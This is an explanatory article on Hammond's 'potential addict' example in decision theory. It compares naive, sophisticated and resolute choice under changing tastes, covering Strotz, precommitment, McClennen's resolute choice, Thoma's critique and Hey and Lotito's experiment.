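# Hammond's potential addict: naive, sophisticated and resolute choice when tastes will change

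## What is the potential addict's problem?

The potential addict is an example from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it wants and believes. The economist Peter Hammond introduced it in his 1976 paper "Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice". A man is wondering whether to start taking an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does him serious harm. He would rather never touch it than end up an addict. But he knows that once he has started, he will no longer want to stop.

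Decision theorists draw problems like this as trees, which run from left to right in time. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains the usual conventions. A square is a choice node, where the agent chooses, and a circle is a chance node, where chance determines what happens next. Every path ends in an outcome. A plan must specify what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach. Hammond's example has no chance nodes, so each plan leads along a single path, and there are only three plans.

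```
                          stop
             start     +----------- a   (takes the drug, then stops)
          +---------- n1
          |            +----------- b   (becomes an addict)
    n0 ---+               continue
          |
          +------------------------ c   (never starts)
             abstain
```

Write x ≻ y when the agent prefers x to y. At n0 the man's ranking is a ≻ c ≻ b. At n1 he can no longer reach c, so only a and b matter, and by then b ≻ a. For the purposes of the example, that reversal is what addiction consists in. (Anyone who turns to Hammond's later writing should watch the letters. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, retold the story in 1997 with a teenager and cigarettes, and there a is continuing and b is stopping.)

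A naive agent, which some authors call myopic, starts at n0 because "start, then stop" has the best outcome of the three plans. It does not ask whether it will actually stop. At n1 it now prefers b, so it continues. It ends with the outcome it had ranked last, although it did what looked best at each node. Accounts differ on how much this agent knows. Lotito attributes myopia to an inability to foresee the conflict. The naive chooser in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry knows how its preferences will change but ignores this when choosing, which seems much harder to excuse.

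A sophisticated agent works backwards. It would continue at n1, so starting leads to b, and a is unavailable even though it appears in the diagram. The agent therefore chooses c over b. c is only its second choice, but the agent does what it planned to do. In his 1997 account, Hammond describes this agent as understanding that it is in a two-person game, in which the other player is itself at n1, with different tastes.

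A resolute agent also predicts that its tastes will change, but it adopts the plan that leads to a, starts, and stops at n1, even though it would by then prefer to continue. Hammond's 1976 discussion deals only with naive and sophisticated choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen formalised resolute choice later, in a 1990 book mainly about choice under risk. He and his critics disagree about whether a rational agent can choose this way.

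### A version with numbers

The example only ranks the outcomes, but invented numbers can illustrate how the three agents differ. Suppose that at n0 the man values a at 10, c at 6 and b at 0. Then the naive agent gets 0, the sophisticated agent 6 and the resolute agent 10. These scores reflect his preferences at n0, and the addict at n1 would dispute them because he prefers b to a.

Suppose a clinic sells an implant that guarantees the agent will stop after a month, so that starting leads to outcome a for certain. The sophisticated agent would otherwise settle for an outcome worth 6, so it would pay up to 4 for the implant (with the price on the same scale as the outcomes). The naive agent would pay nothing because it expects to stop anyway, and the resolute agent would pay nothing because it really will stop. An observer therefore cannot tell whether someone who turns the implant down is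 naive or resolute.

Certainty about one's future tastes is a strong assumption, and Hammond's 1976 analysis left risk out altogether. Suppose instead that starting changes the man's tastes only with probability q. The tree now has a chance node after "start". With probability 1 − q he keeps his present tastes and stops, which is worth 10; with probability q he becomes an addict, which is worth 0. If he weights each value by its probability, starting is worth

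10 × (1 − q) + 0 × q = 10(1 − q),

and this exceeds the 6 he gets from abstaining when q is below 0.4. More generally, if the three outcomes have values A, B and C, with A highest and B lowest, a sophisticated agent starts when q is less than (A − C)/(A − B). Lower the value of addiction from 0 to −90 and the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.04.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents sophisticated choice in much this form, with a column for each set of tastes the agent might later have and a probability above each column. The naive agent behaves as though q were zero. The implant's value also depends on q. When q is below 0.4, the man would start even without the implant, so it is worth only 10q to him, rising from 1 when q is 0.1 to the full 4 at the threshold. A person who starts when q is 0.3 and gets hooked was not necessarily naive, because he may have taken a gamble he judged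 favourable and lost.

### Strotz's consumer

Hammond's example grew out of work on saving. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to spread over the years ahead and chooses the plan that looks best today. Strotz concluded that if the consumer is free to reconsider later, he will generally not stick to the plan, even if all his expectations about his future desires and means prove correct.

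The reason lies in how the consumer discounts the future. At date τ he chooses a path of consumption C(t) so as to maximise

∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where u is the utility of consumption at time t and λ is the weight he gives it. The weight depends on how far t lies from the present, so as the present moves forward the whole pattern of weights moves with it. Take someone who gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4 (the figures are again invented). In 1956 he counts 1958 four-fifths as heavily as 1957. When 1957 arrives he counts 1958 only half as heavily, and he spends money that he had meant to keep. Had his weights been 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the ratio would have been one half on both occasions and the plan would have survived. Strotz proved that this is the only safe case: a consumer who keeps reconsidering will confirm his earlier plans only if he discounts all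 future dates at a constant rate, so that λ(t) = k^t for some constant k.

Strotz called the consumer who fails to notice the problem a spendthrift. A consumer who notices it can either tie his own hands in advance, which Strotz called precommitment, or look for the best plan among those he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Hammond's "sophisticated choice" is a new name for consistent planning.

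Hammond made the analysis more general. A saver's tastes change as time passes, whatever he does, whereas the potential addict's change if he takes the drug, so he can avoid the change by abstaining. Economists call the first kind of change exogenous and the second endogenous. The abstract of the 1976 paper, on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page, covers both with a "dynamic choice function" defined on a decision tree, which is roughly a rule that gives the agent's choice at each node. In this form, only a reversal's place in the tree matters, not its cause. Hammond could then ask, well beyond the theory of consumption, when an agent's choices correspond to a preference relation, which is the subject of his theorem.

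Strotz left open the ethical question of whose tastes should count, though the scores of 0, 6 and 10 might suggest a settled answer. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he wrote, and he thought that weighing their interests raised the familiar difficulties of comparing one person's welfare with another's.

### Ulysses and the mast

Strotz opened his paper with a few lines from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses must sail past the island of the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He would like to hear them and sail on home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. Hearing the song and sailing on corresponds to option a in the drug example, staying on the island to b, and keeping out of earshot to c. Ulysses chooses a fourth option by ordering his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

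The original tree has no branch for the ropes, so Hammond treats them as a new option, d, which gives Ulysses what he wanted from a without letting him choose b once the singing has started. Ulysses now has, in effect, only one decision to make, at n0.

In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) returns to the story and draws it as four trees, each with more branches than the last. In the first, naive sailors see a short route past the island and a long detour. The second adds what happens on the short route, where the sailor must either go on or tarry and die. A sophisticated sailor with only this tree takes the detour and gets home late. The sorceress Circe then suggests stopping the sailors' ears with wax, and after that the ropes. Ulysses can put off deciding on the ropes until the ship has turned towards the island,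 but he has to decide before he can hear the Sirens, while he still has the tastes he had at n0.

Precommitment, then, enlarges the decision tree, and a sophisticated agent chooses from the larger tree in the usual way. With the invented numbers, being tied up is worthwhile as long as the discomfort lowers Ulysses's payoff by less than 4. Precommitment differs from resolute choice, though both can end in something close to *a*, because a resolute Ulysses would listen with his hands free and steer for home.

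In the strict sense, precommitment takes the later option away. Strotz used the word more loosely, to include imposing a penalty on one's future self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who joins a pension scheme that charges heavily for early withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. She could still spend the money, but when the moment comes she no longer wants to. In the tree, the ropes cut off a branch at n1, while the penalty makes the outcome at the end of that branch worse.

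People do pay for such arrangements. Strotz mentions Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, and admits to taking his salary in twelve monthly instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned interest. He thought the real puzzle was why precommitment is not more common, and he explained it by uncertainty. People unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will also pay to keep their options open. An implant that forces a man to stop is a poor purchase if there is a fair chance he will have good reason to go on.

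### Changed tastes and other reasons for dropping a plan

People abandon most plans for reasons other than a change in tastes. Lotito's requirement that an agent carry out the plan it adopted exempts cases of new information and involuntary error. Suppose the man starts the drug, means to stop after a month, and then learns that stopping suddenly is dangerous. If he continues for a while, his tastes may not have changed. He has learned that one of the outcomes was not what he thought, and a more careful plan would have included a branch for that discovery. Or suppose he miscounts his doses and takes one too many. He still prefers a to b, but has made a mistake in pursuing a. The potential addict, by contrast, continues because he now prefers to. He learns nothing at n1 that he could not have known at n0, and he makes no such mistake.

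Loss of control is harder to distinguish from a change of tastes, because it is so much a part of what people ordinarily mean by addiction. An addict who wants to stop and cannot has not changed his ranking of a and b. He has no option to stop at n1, so a correct tree would leave that branch out. Hammond's wording sometimes blurs this difference. In the 2026 paper, Hammond remarks that no earlier sailor had had the will-power to leave the Sirens' island, and calls this the essential characteristic of the potential addict example. But a sailor who lacks will-power wants to leave and stays anyway, while a sailor whose tastes have changed does not want to leave. Real addicts may well alternate between these conditions, but Hammond's 1976 example requires a change of tastes, with both branches open at n1 and the agent preferring b.

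The naive agent ends with b and the sophisticated agent with c, whether the later self is unwilling to stop or unable to. The resolute agent, however, can reach a only if he is able to stop once he has started. If he is unable to, he ends with b like the naive agent, whatever he resolved at n0.

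## What did Hammond prove about naive and sophisticated choice?

Hammond proved in 1976 that naive and sophisticated agents both fail a test of rationality, because no single preference ordering can account for either agent's choices. The sophisticated agent fails even though it seems to handle the drug well, never starting and doing exactly what it planned.

The abstract on Hammond's University of Warwick page states the result in terms of the dynamic choice function, the agent's rule for choosing at each node. The function is consistent if the agent's actual choices match its planned ones. The agent is coherent if its choices correspond to a preference relation over outcomes. Hammond showed that, under some special assumptions, the naive and sophisticated agents are both coherent if they make the same choices and both incoherent if they do not. They make the same choices when tastes are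 "essentially consistent", meaning that tastes may change, but never in a way that makes the two agents choose differently.

One can check consistency in a single decision tree by comparing what the agent planned with what it did, but checking coherence requires comparing the agent's choices from different sets of outcomes.

### A cycle of choices

Keep a and b where they were, behind n1, and offer the man two outcomes at a time.

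If b is missing, starting leads to a for certain, as it did with the implant, so both agents start, choosing a over c. If a is missing, the drug is one that nobody can give up. Starting then leads to b, so both agents abstain, choosing c over b. If c is missing, the agent cannot avoid n1, like a patient whose doctors have already put him on the drug. Once there, he wants to continue, so both agents choose b over a.

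So each agent chooses a over c, c over b, and b over a. No ordering can contain this cycle, because anyone who ranks a above c and c above b must also rank a above b. A circular preference relation can't account for the agents' choices either. When all three outcomes are available, each is ranked below one of the others, so the relation has no best outcome. Yet the naive agent ends up at b and the sophisticated agent at c.

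Removing an outcome that an agent did not get can also change the outcome it does get. The sophisticated agent gets c from the full tree, but switches to a if b, which it was avoiding, is removed. The naive agent gets b from the full tree, but switches to c if a, which it never reaches, is removed. Someone with a fixed ranking would do neither, because the best of three outcomes is still the best after one of the others is removed.

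All this depends on the man having to pass through n1 to reach a or b. If he could make the whole choice at n0, he would follow the ranking a ≻ c ≻ b and never contradict himself.

Foresight prevents the addiction but not the incoherence, because it changes only which plans the agent believes it can carry out. The man still uses his tastes at n0 to choose whether to go on to n1 and his tastes at n1 to choose between a and b, and the two sets of tastes rank a and b differently. A sophisticated agent takes this difference into account when planning but doesn't remove it.

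### One agent or two?

In 1997, Hammond compared the potential addict's problem to a two-person game in which the man at n1 is, in effect, "an entirely different agent". A naive agent who ignores this seems to Hammond "obviously irrational". A sophisticated agent is rational "in a sense", but only because he recognises that he is in such a game.

On this reading the theorem is much less surprising. Suppose Ann decides whether to let Ben choose between a and b. Nobody would expect the outcomes to reveal one person's preferences, however well Ann predicts Ben. But this reading also makes it hard to say what is good for the man. The implant satisfies the preferences of the player at n0 and frustrates those of the player at n1, and nothing in the game determines whose preferences should count.

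Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, raise this difficulty about models with a separate self for each period. They offer another interpretation, in which the person's preferences never change but he cares about the options he had as well as the one he took. In the drug example, he would always most like to stop with no chance of continuing. But if the drug is within reach, he would rather continue than stop, because resisting it would be too unpleasant. He therefore wants the implant, and without it he continues once he has started, though he has not changed his mind. He is also better off with the implant at every date. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that both interpretations fit the same observed behaviour, so his choices cannot show which is right.

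### When the two agents agree

Not every reversal of tastes causes incoherence. Suppose the man prefers a to b at n0 but b to a at n1. At n0 he may rank c above both, between them or below both, which gives three cases.

| Ranking at n0 | Naive agent gets | Sophisticated agent gets | Ordering that fits all the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| c ≻ a ≻ b | c | c | c ≻ b ≻ a |
| a ≻ b ≻ c | b | b | b ≻ a ≻ c |
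| a ≻ c ≻ b | b | c | none |

A man with the ranking in the top row dislikes the drug even when it does no harm. He never starts, so it doesn't matter that he would have been unable to bring himself to stop. The middle row might describe a patient in severe pain who would like to take a painkiller for a while but would rather become dependent than go without. He starts whether or not he foresees what will follow. Predicting the reversal changes what the agent does at n0 only in the bottom row, which is the potential addict's. In these trees, as Hammond's equivalence states, an ordering exists exactly when the naive and sophisticated agents end in the same place.

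The patient in pain also shows that coherence and consistency are separate properties. If he is naive, he plans to stop and then does not, so he is inconsistent. His choices are still coherent, because the ordering b ≻ a ≻ c fits all of them. The sophisticated potential addict is consistent, because he carries out his plan, but his choices are incoherent.

Consumers can be in the patient's position too. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, consider someone who spreads her wealth over three periods and whose tastes change after the first. Pollak had observed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated consumers spend identically if their utility is logarithmic. Selden and Wei found broader conditions for this. In one of their examples the consumer's utility in period one is

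(x₁x₂)^(1/4) + (x₁x₃)^(1/2),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts she consumes in each period. In period two she has new tastes that treat the two remaining periods alike.

Suppose the consumer has 120 to spend over three periods and every price is 1. If she is naive, she spends 60 in period one and plans to spend about 1.5 in period two and 58.5 in period three. In period two she instead spends 30 and leaves 30. A sophisticated consumer foresees this even split but also spends 60 in period one. Whatever fractions of the remainder go to the later periods, her first-period utility is highest when x₁(120 − x₁) is highest, which is at x₁ = 60. Both consumers therefore spend 60, 30 and 30, although the naive one does not follow her original plan.

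Selden and Wei call such tastes effectively consistent, because a single unchanging utility function would produce the same spending at all prices. Changing tastes generally expose people to a Dutch book, a series of trades that leaves them poorer for nothing. Selden and Wei add that nobody can do this in a market to a consumer whose tastes are effectively consistent.

Their guarantee covers choices that a consumer makes by dividing a budget at given prices. It would not hold in every decision tree. If she could choose between the bundles (60, 1.5, 58.5) and (60, 30, 30) only at a later node, and were offered at the outset a third bundle that she ranks between them, she would be in the potential addict's position. Whether changing tastes cause harm therefore depends on the available choices as well as on the tastes.

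### Two meanings of "dynamic consistency"

Readers of this literature can easily be misled by the phrase "dynamic consistency", because authors use it for two conditions.

Lotito's review, like most work that builds on Strotz, uses the requirement that an agent carry out its plan. The naive potential addict violates this requirement, while the sophisticated one satisfies it.

Hammond's 1997 definition of dynamic consistency is much weaker. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the part of a decision tree from any node onwards is treated as a separate tree, he behaves in it just as he does at the same nodes of the full tree. The naive addict meets this condition because he continues at n1 after starting at n0, and would also continue if the problem had begun at n1 with him already addicted. He departs from his plan, but his behaviour at n1 is the same in both trees. Hammond calls the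 condition "almost a tautology" and notes that one could drop it with little loss by defining behaviour at a node as behaviour in the tree that starts there.

It is not quite empty, though, because the resolute agent can satisfy the condition about plans while violating Hammond's. The agent stops at n1 because of a plan it made at n0. If the problem had begun at n1, with the same craving and no earlier plan, the agent would not have had that reason to stop.

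The double meaning probably explains a puzzling remark in Lotito's review, that by Hammond's definitions naive and sophisticated choice are both consistent though both are incoherent. If the remark were about plans, it would be false of the naive addict. Lotito also finds in Hammond's 1982 papers a notion of consistency that nobody can violate, because whatever an agent does at a node is a step in some plan that was still open to it, and so any sequence of moves carries out some plan.

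### Telling the two agents apart

Strotz defined consistent planning by what the agent expects itself to do, but nobody can observe expectations directly. Gul and Pesendorfer instead look for evidence in choices. They ask how an agent ranks, in advance, the sets of options it might face later. In the drug example, this means asking how much the man at n0 would value reaching n1 with only a available, only b, or both.

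Gul and Pesendorfer's central axiom, No Compromise, requires that two sets of options combined be as good as one of them alone. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about what he will end up choosing and feels sure what it will be. On the scale used earlier, a alone is worth 10 to the man and b alone is worth 0. The sophisticated agent expects to choose b, so it values having both at 0. The naive agent values having both at 10 because it expects to choose a. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that an agent with complete and transitive preferences over such sets satisfies No Compromise if and only if a general version of Strotz's model describes it.

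Both agents pass this test, so it shows what the man expects but not whether he is right. It also excludes people who are unsure of their future tastes. A man who thinks the drug has a 0.2 chance of changing him values having both options at 8, a compromise between 10 and 0.

To tell the naive agent from the sophisticated one, we also have to observe the choice at n1, where both choose b. Removing a, which neither takes, makes no difference to the sophisticated agent at n0, because reaching n1 is worth 0 to it either way. For the naive agent, the value of reaching n1 falls from 10 to 0. Gul and Pesendorfer showed that this test is general. If an agent's later choices in each period maximise some objective, its earlier expectations are correct exactly when removing options it would not choose later makes no difference to it now.

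Gul and Pesendorfer proved that when amounts can vary continuously, the model of consistent planning can fail for a broad class of agents biased towards current consumption as soon as there are more than three periods. In their four-period example, the agent gives all later consumption half the weight of current consumption and begins by picking a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8.

- In period one it consumes 1 − γ, so a lower γ means more now.
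- In period two it either consumes 1 and leaves the next choice open, or consumes 0.4 and secures 1 in each of the last two periods.
- In period three, if it left the choice open, it can have γ at once or wait a period for 1. It waits only if γ is no more than 0.5.

The agent in period two secures the later consumption only if it expects not to wait in period three, which requires a γ above 0.5. The agent in period one wants that consumption secured, so it also wants γ above 0.5, but as little above as possible. Because there is no smallest number above 0.5, any plan it chooses could be slightly improved, and no best plan exists. The potential addict does not face this problem, because he has only three outcomes to choose from. Gul and Pesendorfer propose a substitute model for the continuous case, based on the costs of self-control. No finite set of observations could distinguish it from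 Strotz's model.

### Present bias

Much of the later work on naive and sophisticated agents concerns present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Unlike the addict's change of taste, this bias does not depend on what the person does. It is the same every day and always favors the current day. Real addiction may involve both. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) model the self-control problems behind harmful addictions as present bias and examine how much a person's awareness of the bias matters.

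In the drug example, the sophisticated agent does better than the naive one by the standards of n0. With present bias, the sophisticated agent can do far worse than the naive one. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) describe an agent that can collect a growing reward once, on a day it chooses. Suppose the reward is 1 on day 0 and grows by a factor of 1.9 each day until day 10, when it reaches about 613. The agent gives double weight to anything it gets today.

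The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. On day 9 it would take the reward, because twice that day's amount is more than the amount on day 10. Knowing this, it would take the reward on day 8 for the same reason, and so on back to day 0, when it takes 1. The naive agent expects to hold out until day 10, so it waits until day 9, when it gives in and collects about 323. With more days, the sophisticated agent's share of the best possible reward shrinks exponentially. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a naive agent, in any problem of this kind, collects at least the best possible reward divided by the bias factor, which here means at least half.

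Costs have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent must do an unpleasant task on one of the eleven days, and its cost grows in the same way. The naive agent keeps planning to do it the next day and ends up doing it at a cost of 613, while the sophisticated agent foresees the result of delaying and does it at once, at a cost of 1. In general, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, a sophisticated agent's cost is never more than the lowest possible cost multiplied by the bias factor, whereas a naive agent's cost can be exponentially higher than the lowest.

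The reward example needs more than two choice points. At the last one there is nothing left to predict, so naive and sophisticated agents with the same tastes choose alike. In the addict's tree, the sophisticated agent at n0 therefore knows what the naive agent would end up with, and can have it too if it wants. Over eleven days, the naive agent gains because its later selves are also naive and keep waiting, each expecting to wait longer. The sophisticated agent has no naive later selves to benefit from, but it can precommit. If it can arrange in advance to make the reward unavailable on day 9, it will wait on every earlier day and collect the full 613.

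## Can it be rational to keep to the plan after one's tastes have changed?

The sophisticated agent never starts the drug unless it can buy an implant that will make it stop. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen argued that a rational agent does not need the implant, since it can start the drug and then stop because that was its plan.

At n0 the agent likes the plan "start, then stop" best, but it knows that it will prefer to continue at n1. A sophisticated agent concludes that this plan is unavailable. McClennen's resolute agent does not, because it need not act on its tastes at n1. It treats its first evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future", a phrase that Lotito quotes, and at n1 it does what the plan requires. It does better than a sophisticated agent by its tastes at n0, and it uses no resources on precommitment.

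McClennen saw this as cooperation between the person at n0 and the person at n1. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 1998) quotes his description of "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The arrangement has to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another.

### The condition that resolute choice gives up

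Resolute choice violates separability, the condition that an agent at a later node should choose as it would if the decision problem began there. Hammond's 1997 definition of dynamic consistency is much the same. Someone at n1 with the addict's craving and no earlier plan would continue, so separability requires the resolute agent to continue too.

Two more conditions are that the agent carries out the plan it adopts, and that it judges a plan the same way whether it makes all the choices at once or one at a time. Nobody with the addict's tastes can satisfy both of these and separability. If he could make all his choices at n0, he would pick the plan that leads to a, so the second condition requires him to adopt that plan when he chooses one step at a time. Separability then requires him to continue at n1, which violates the first condition. In McClennen's analysis, as Lotito sets it out,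 each type of agent gives up a different condition.

| Agent | Carries out its plan | Satisfies separability | Judges a plan the same way in one step or several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | no | yes | yes |
| Sophisticated | yes | yes | no |
| Resolute | yes | no | yes |

The sophisticated agent's concession is easy to overlook. It would choose a if it could choose once and for all, yet it rejects the same plan when the plan comes in two steps. So McClennen's opponents cannot simply complain that resolute choice breaks a rule, because every agent with these tastes breaks one. They have to show that separability is the wrong one to break. (It is also a premise in arguments for expected utility theory, which were McClennen's main target.)

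### What the later self gains

McClennen mainly had in mind problems of risk in which the agent's preferences among lotteries stay the same, and the conflict arises because some of the risk has passed by the time the agent chooses again. The addict at n1, however, has new tastes, and he needs a reason to act on tastes he no longer has.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, reads McClennen as arguing that resolve is worthwhile when the agent, at every point, judges its result at least as good as the result of sophisticated choice. For the addict, that means comparing a with c. At n0 he prefers a. At n1 we know only that he prefers b to a. Hammond did not need to rank c at n1, since the addict can no longer choose it by then, but McClennen's argument depends on that ranking.

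If the man at n1 would rather stop now than never have started (b ≻ a ≻ c), both selves do better with resolute choice than with sophisticated choice. But if stopping means months of misery, he may wish he had never touched the drug rather than have to give it up (b ≻ c ≻ a). The resolute plan then makes the later self worse off for the sake of the earlier one, so "cooperation" is a misleading word for it.

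Even the first ranking is awkward for McClennen. The later self gains from having started, but he already has that gain by n1. The only part of the bargain left is for him to stop, and he would prefer to continue.

In Thoma's own example, someone plans to watch one episode of a series in her coffee break and then go back to work. She would rather watch one than none, and none than two, because a second episode would leave her work unfinished. After the first episode she would rather watch a second than stop, though she still prefers one to none. Later she returns to her original ranking and wishes she had stopped at one.

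The viewer's choice has the same structure as the addict's, with one episode as a, two as b and none as c. A sophisticated viewer foresees that she would watch the second episode, so she leaves the television off, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none. By her preferences at every moment, she would do better to resolve to watch one episode and then stop. Her temptation also passes, so she later returns to preferring one episode to two, whereas nothing in Hammond's example implies that the addict will ever want his old life back. Television therefore supports McClennen's argument much better than the drug does, but Thoma thinks the argument fails even there.

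### The authority of past tastes

Thoma's objection concerns what it means to do well by one's own standards. Decision theorists usually measure an agent's success by its preferences over outcomes, and in these examples those preferences change. The viewer who has just finished an episode now prefers watching two to watching one. She preferred one half an hour ago, but on this measure an abandoned preference gives her no more reason to act than an abandoned opinion does.

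McClennen answers that the later self benefits from the arrangement, as people do when they cooperate. Thoma tests this comparison on Hume's story of two farmers whose fields ripen at different times. Both would gain if B helped with A's harvest now and A helped with B's later, but once A's crop is in, A has no selfish reason to help B.

Thoma argues that if a person's successive selves are like separate people, the later self never promised anything. It is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour, hoping for help in return, has harvested the rest of his field uninvited. Helping the neighbour might be kind, but a farmer who cares only about his own harvest is not irrational to refuse. If the selves are instead one person, that person has changed her mind. If B secures A's promise of help but then takes a dislike to A and wants to harvest alone, A would do B no service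 by turning up anyway.

McClennen needs the later self to be close enough to the earlier one to regard the resolution as its own, yet distant enough that its new preferences do not simply replace the old ones. Thoma doubts that both can be true. People do seem to manage something like this when they say "I decided to stop, so I'm stopping" while plainly wanting to go on, but that does not settle Thoma's question, which is whether they would be irrational to give in.

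Thoma suggests a different defence of holding out. A preference is often a quick summary of many desires, and the summary can be wrong. If the viewer's deeper desires favour one episode all along, she has most reason to stop even as she reaches for the remote control, and she needs no agreement with her earlier self. If her deeper desires have changed too, the agreement does not help her. Thoma allows one exception, for someone whose desires don't settle whether one episode or two is better but clearly favour one over none. Such a person has reason to stick to one ranking, because switching between rankings could leave her with no television at all.

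On Thoma's account, whether an addict has good reason to stop at n1 depends on what his craving is. He has good reason if he still cares most about his health and his children, and the craving has crowded them out for the moment. Hammond's addict has no such reason, because his tastes have really changed.

### When to drop a resolution

Any sensible defender of resolute choice accepts that people should reconsider some plans. If the man learns that stopping suddenly is dangerous, he should reconsider his. It is harder to say what he should do when he has learned nothing new and only his tastes have changed.

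The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a test, which Thoma sets out. At n1, the man may drop his resolution if keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Without the resolution he would have been sophisticated and got c, so he has to compare a with c by his present tastes. He must stop if he is glad he tried the drug, but may continue if he wishes he had never started. A man who will come to wish this should foresee at n0 that his resolution would not hold, so he abstains, as a sophisticated agent would.

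This result is attractive because it limits resolve to cases where both selves gain. Thoma replies that the test favours the earlier self. Judged by the viewer's tastes after one episode, the best policy would let her resolve to watch two and then do so. Gauthier's test does not support that resolution, because at the start she would rather watch nothing than watch two. Once the first episode is over, she has no reason to accept a test that favours her earlier tastes.

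Gauthier later appealed to what people want for other occasions. Someone who wants a second episode today may still want to stop at one tomorrow, and he thought she should act on that more distant preference today as well. Thoma replies that the viewer would prefer a policy of stopping at one every day except today. Making an exception of today may be weak or childish, but it does not go against any preference she has at the time. The same is true of an addict who means to give up tomorrow. Gauthier's argument also fails to reach an addict who is content to go on for good, since he has no distant preference to act on.

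The earlier preference is not always the wiser one. Thoma borrows an example from Chrisoula Andreou in which a well-informed woman resolves to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her request may well reflect what she really cares about better than her resolution did.

### Resolve under other names

Resolve differs from precommitment, though some critics suspect it is nothing more. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, encourage that suspicion by comparing the resolute person to Ulysses, who "metaphorically" ties himself to the mast. The ropes would remove the option of continuing (b), whereas a resolute agent at n1 could still continue but chooses not to.

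The suspicion that resolve is just another preference is harder to answer. Suppose the man would hate to break his resolution. Continuing is then a different outcome for him than for someone who had never resolved to stop. If continuing is worth 5 more to him than stopping, before counting any guilt, but guilt at breaking his word to himself would reduce that value by 7, he now prefers to stop. A sophisticated agent with these feelings would start the drug and give it up on time. Making the resolution would work like the early-withdrawal charge in a pension scheme, with guilt in place of the fee. If guilt would reduce the value by only 3, he would continue, and he would know this at n0.

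Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, recommends this kind of treatment in general. He argues that standard decision theory can meet many familiar criticisms by widening what counts as a consequence. A resolution that matters to the agent would then be part of the description of the outcomes. He also argues that most critics have not appreciated how adaptable the theory is, though he names McClennen as one of the few who understand it.

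This accounts for people who feel bound by their resolutions, but not for the person McClennen had in mind, who stops because of the plan even though he would lose nothing by breaking it. A follower of Hammond can say that such a person has no reason to stop. But he cannot also insist that anyone who does stop had a hidden preference for stopping, because his theory would then fit any behaviour.

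### Can people do it?

A good reason to stop does not help someone who cannot act on it. Jaffray, who wanted to turn resolute choice into a practical method for advising people, calls its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem. Resolute choice requires the later selves to cooperate, but game theorists would expect each self to do what suits it best and to predict that the others will do the same, which is sophisticated choice.

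He replies that the selves belong to one person and so have some interests in common, and that they cannot hide their intentions from each other. Neither reply helps the addict much. The only question the addict faces at n1 is whether to stop, and on that question his interests are the opposite of what they were. And a sophisticated agent abstains because he can see his later intentions.

Jaffray also describes a more modest form of cooperation, in which each self promises to avoid any choice that belongs only to dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another plan would pay at least as much in every case and more in some. Successive selves who all want more money could accept this promise. The addict's selves share no such measure, and by his tastes at n1 nothing is better than b, so the promise would not stop him from choosing b.

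There is some experimental evidence on whether people can be resolute about money. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007, published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2009), Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York a series of decision trees. In one tree, the student chose between two gambles. The first paid £31 with probability 0.25 and £1 otherwise. The second paid nothing with probability 0.75, and otherwise let her then choose between £30 for certain and a 0.8 chance of £50.

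A student who likes certainty would take £30 for sure over a 0.8 chance of £50. At the outset, though, the second gamble gives her either a 0.25 chance of £30 or a 0.2 chance of £50. Since neither is certain, she prefers the chance of £50. If she also prefers that chance to the £31 gamble, her position is much like the addict's. The best plan is to enter and try for £50 (a), the worst is to enter and take the £30 (b), and the £31 gamble is in between (c). But if she reaches the further choice, she will want the £30.

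A naive student enters planning to try for the £50, but takes the £30 if she gets the chance. She ends up with a gamble that pays £1 less than the one she turned down, whether she is lucky or not. A sophisticated student takes the £31 gamble at the start. A resolute student enters and tries for the £50.

Each student faced twelve decision trees: four structures, each with three sets of stakes. The students made choices in the trees and also bid against each other, in groups of five, for the right to play them. The bids matter because a sophisticated student should bid less for a tree than a resolute one if she does not expect to carry out its best plan. A random draw then picked one tree, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and kept the winnings, which gave everyone a reason to bid what a tree was worth to them.

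People often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so Hey and Lotito used maximum likelihood to classify each student from all twelve bids and twelve sets of choices. They calculated how probable these responses would be if the student were naive, resolute or sophisticated, with whatever attitude to risk fitted best, and assigned the student to the type that made the responses most probable. Half the students came out as naive, 40% as resolute and 10% as sophisticated.

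The three types do not differ for a student who obeys expected utility theory, so some of these labels mean little. Among the 28 students who clearly departed from the theory, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and only one sophisticated. Hey and Lotito had expected resolute choice to be difficult and were surprised that so many students were resolute. They suggest that the 15 minutes students spent on each set of trees gave them time to settle on a strategy.

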